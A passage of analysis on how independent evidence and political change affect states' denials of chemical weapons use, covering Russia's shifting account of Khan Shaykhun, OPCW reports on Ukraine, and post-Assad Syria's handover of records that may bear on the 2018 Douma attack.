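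Independent evidence can also force an accused state to change its story. After Khan Shaykhun, Russia first said a Syrian air strike had hit a rebel store of chemical weapons. Once samples from both sides had tested positive for sarin, Russia argued instead that somebody had released it on the ground. It still denied that Syria was responsible, but no longer disputed that people had breathed sarin. Cases where published methods had the same effect are harder to find. The OPCW's reports on Ukraine described how its teams had checked the evidence, and Russia responded by verbally attacking the experts.

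The clearest reversal came from Syria, because of new leaders rather than new evidence. For years its government denied the attacks and kept the IIT out. Since Assad fell, his successors have handed over his government's papers and taken inspectors to hidden weapons. They are no more neutral about Assad than he was, so other governments have little reason to treat their change of position as proof. The papers could be more persuasive. If they include genuine flight orders for 7 April 2018, the states that abstained in 2021 will have a kind of evidence about Douma that nobody could show them then.
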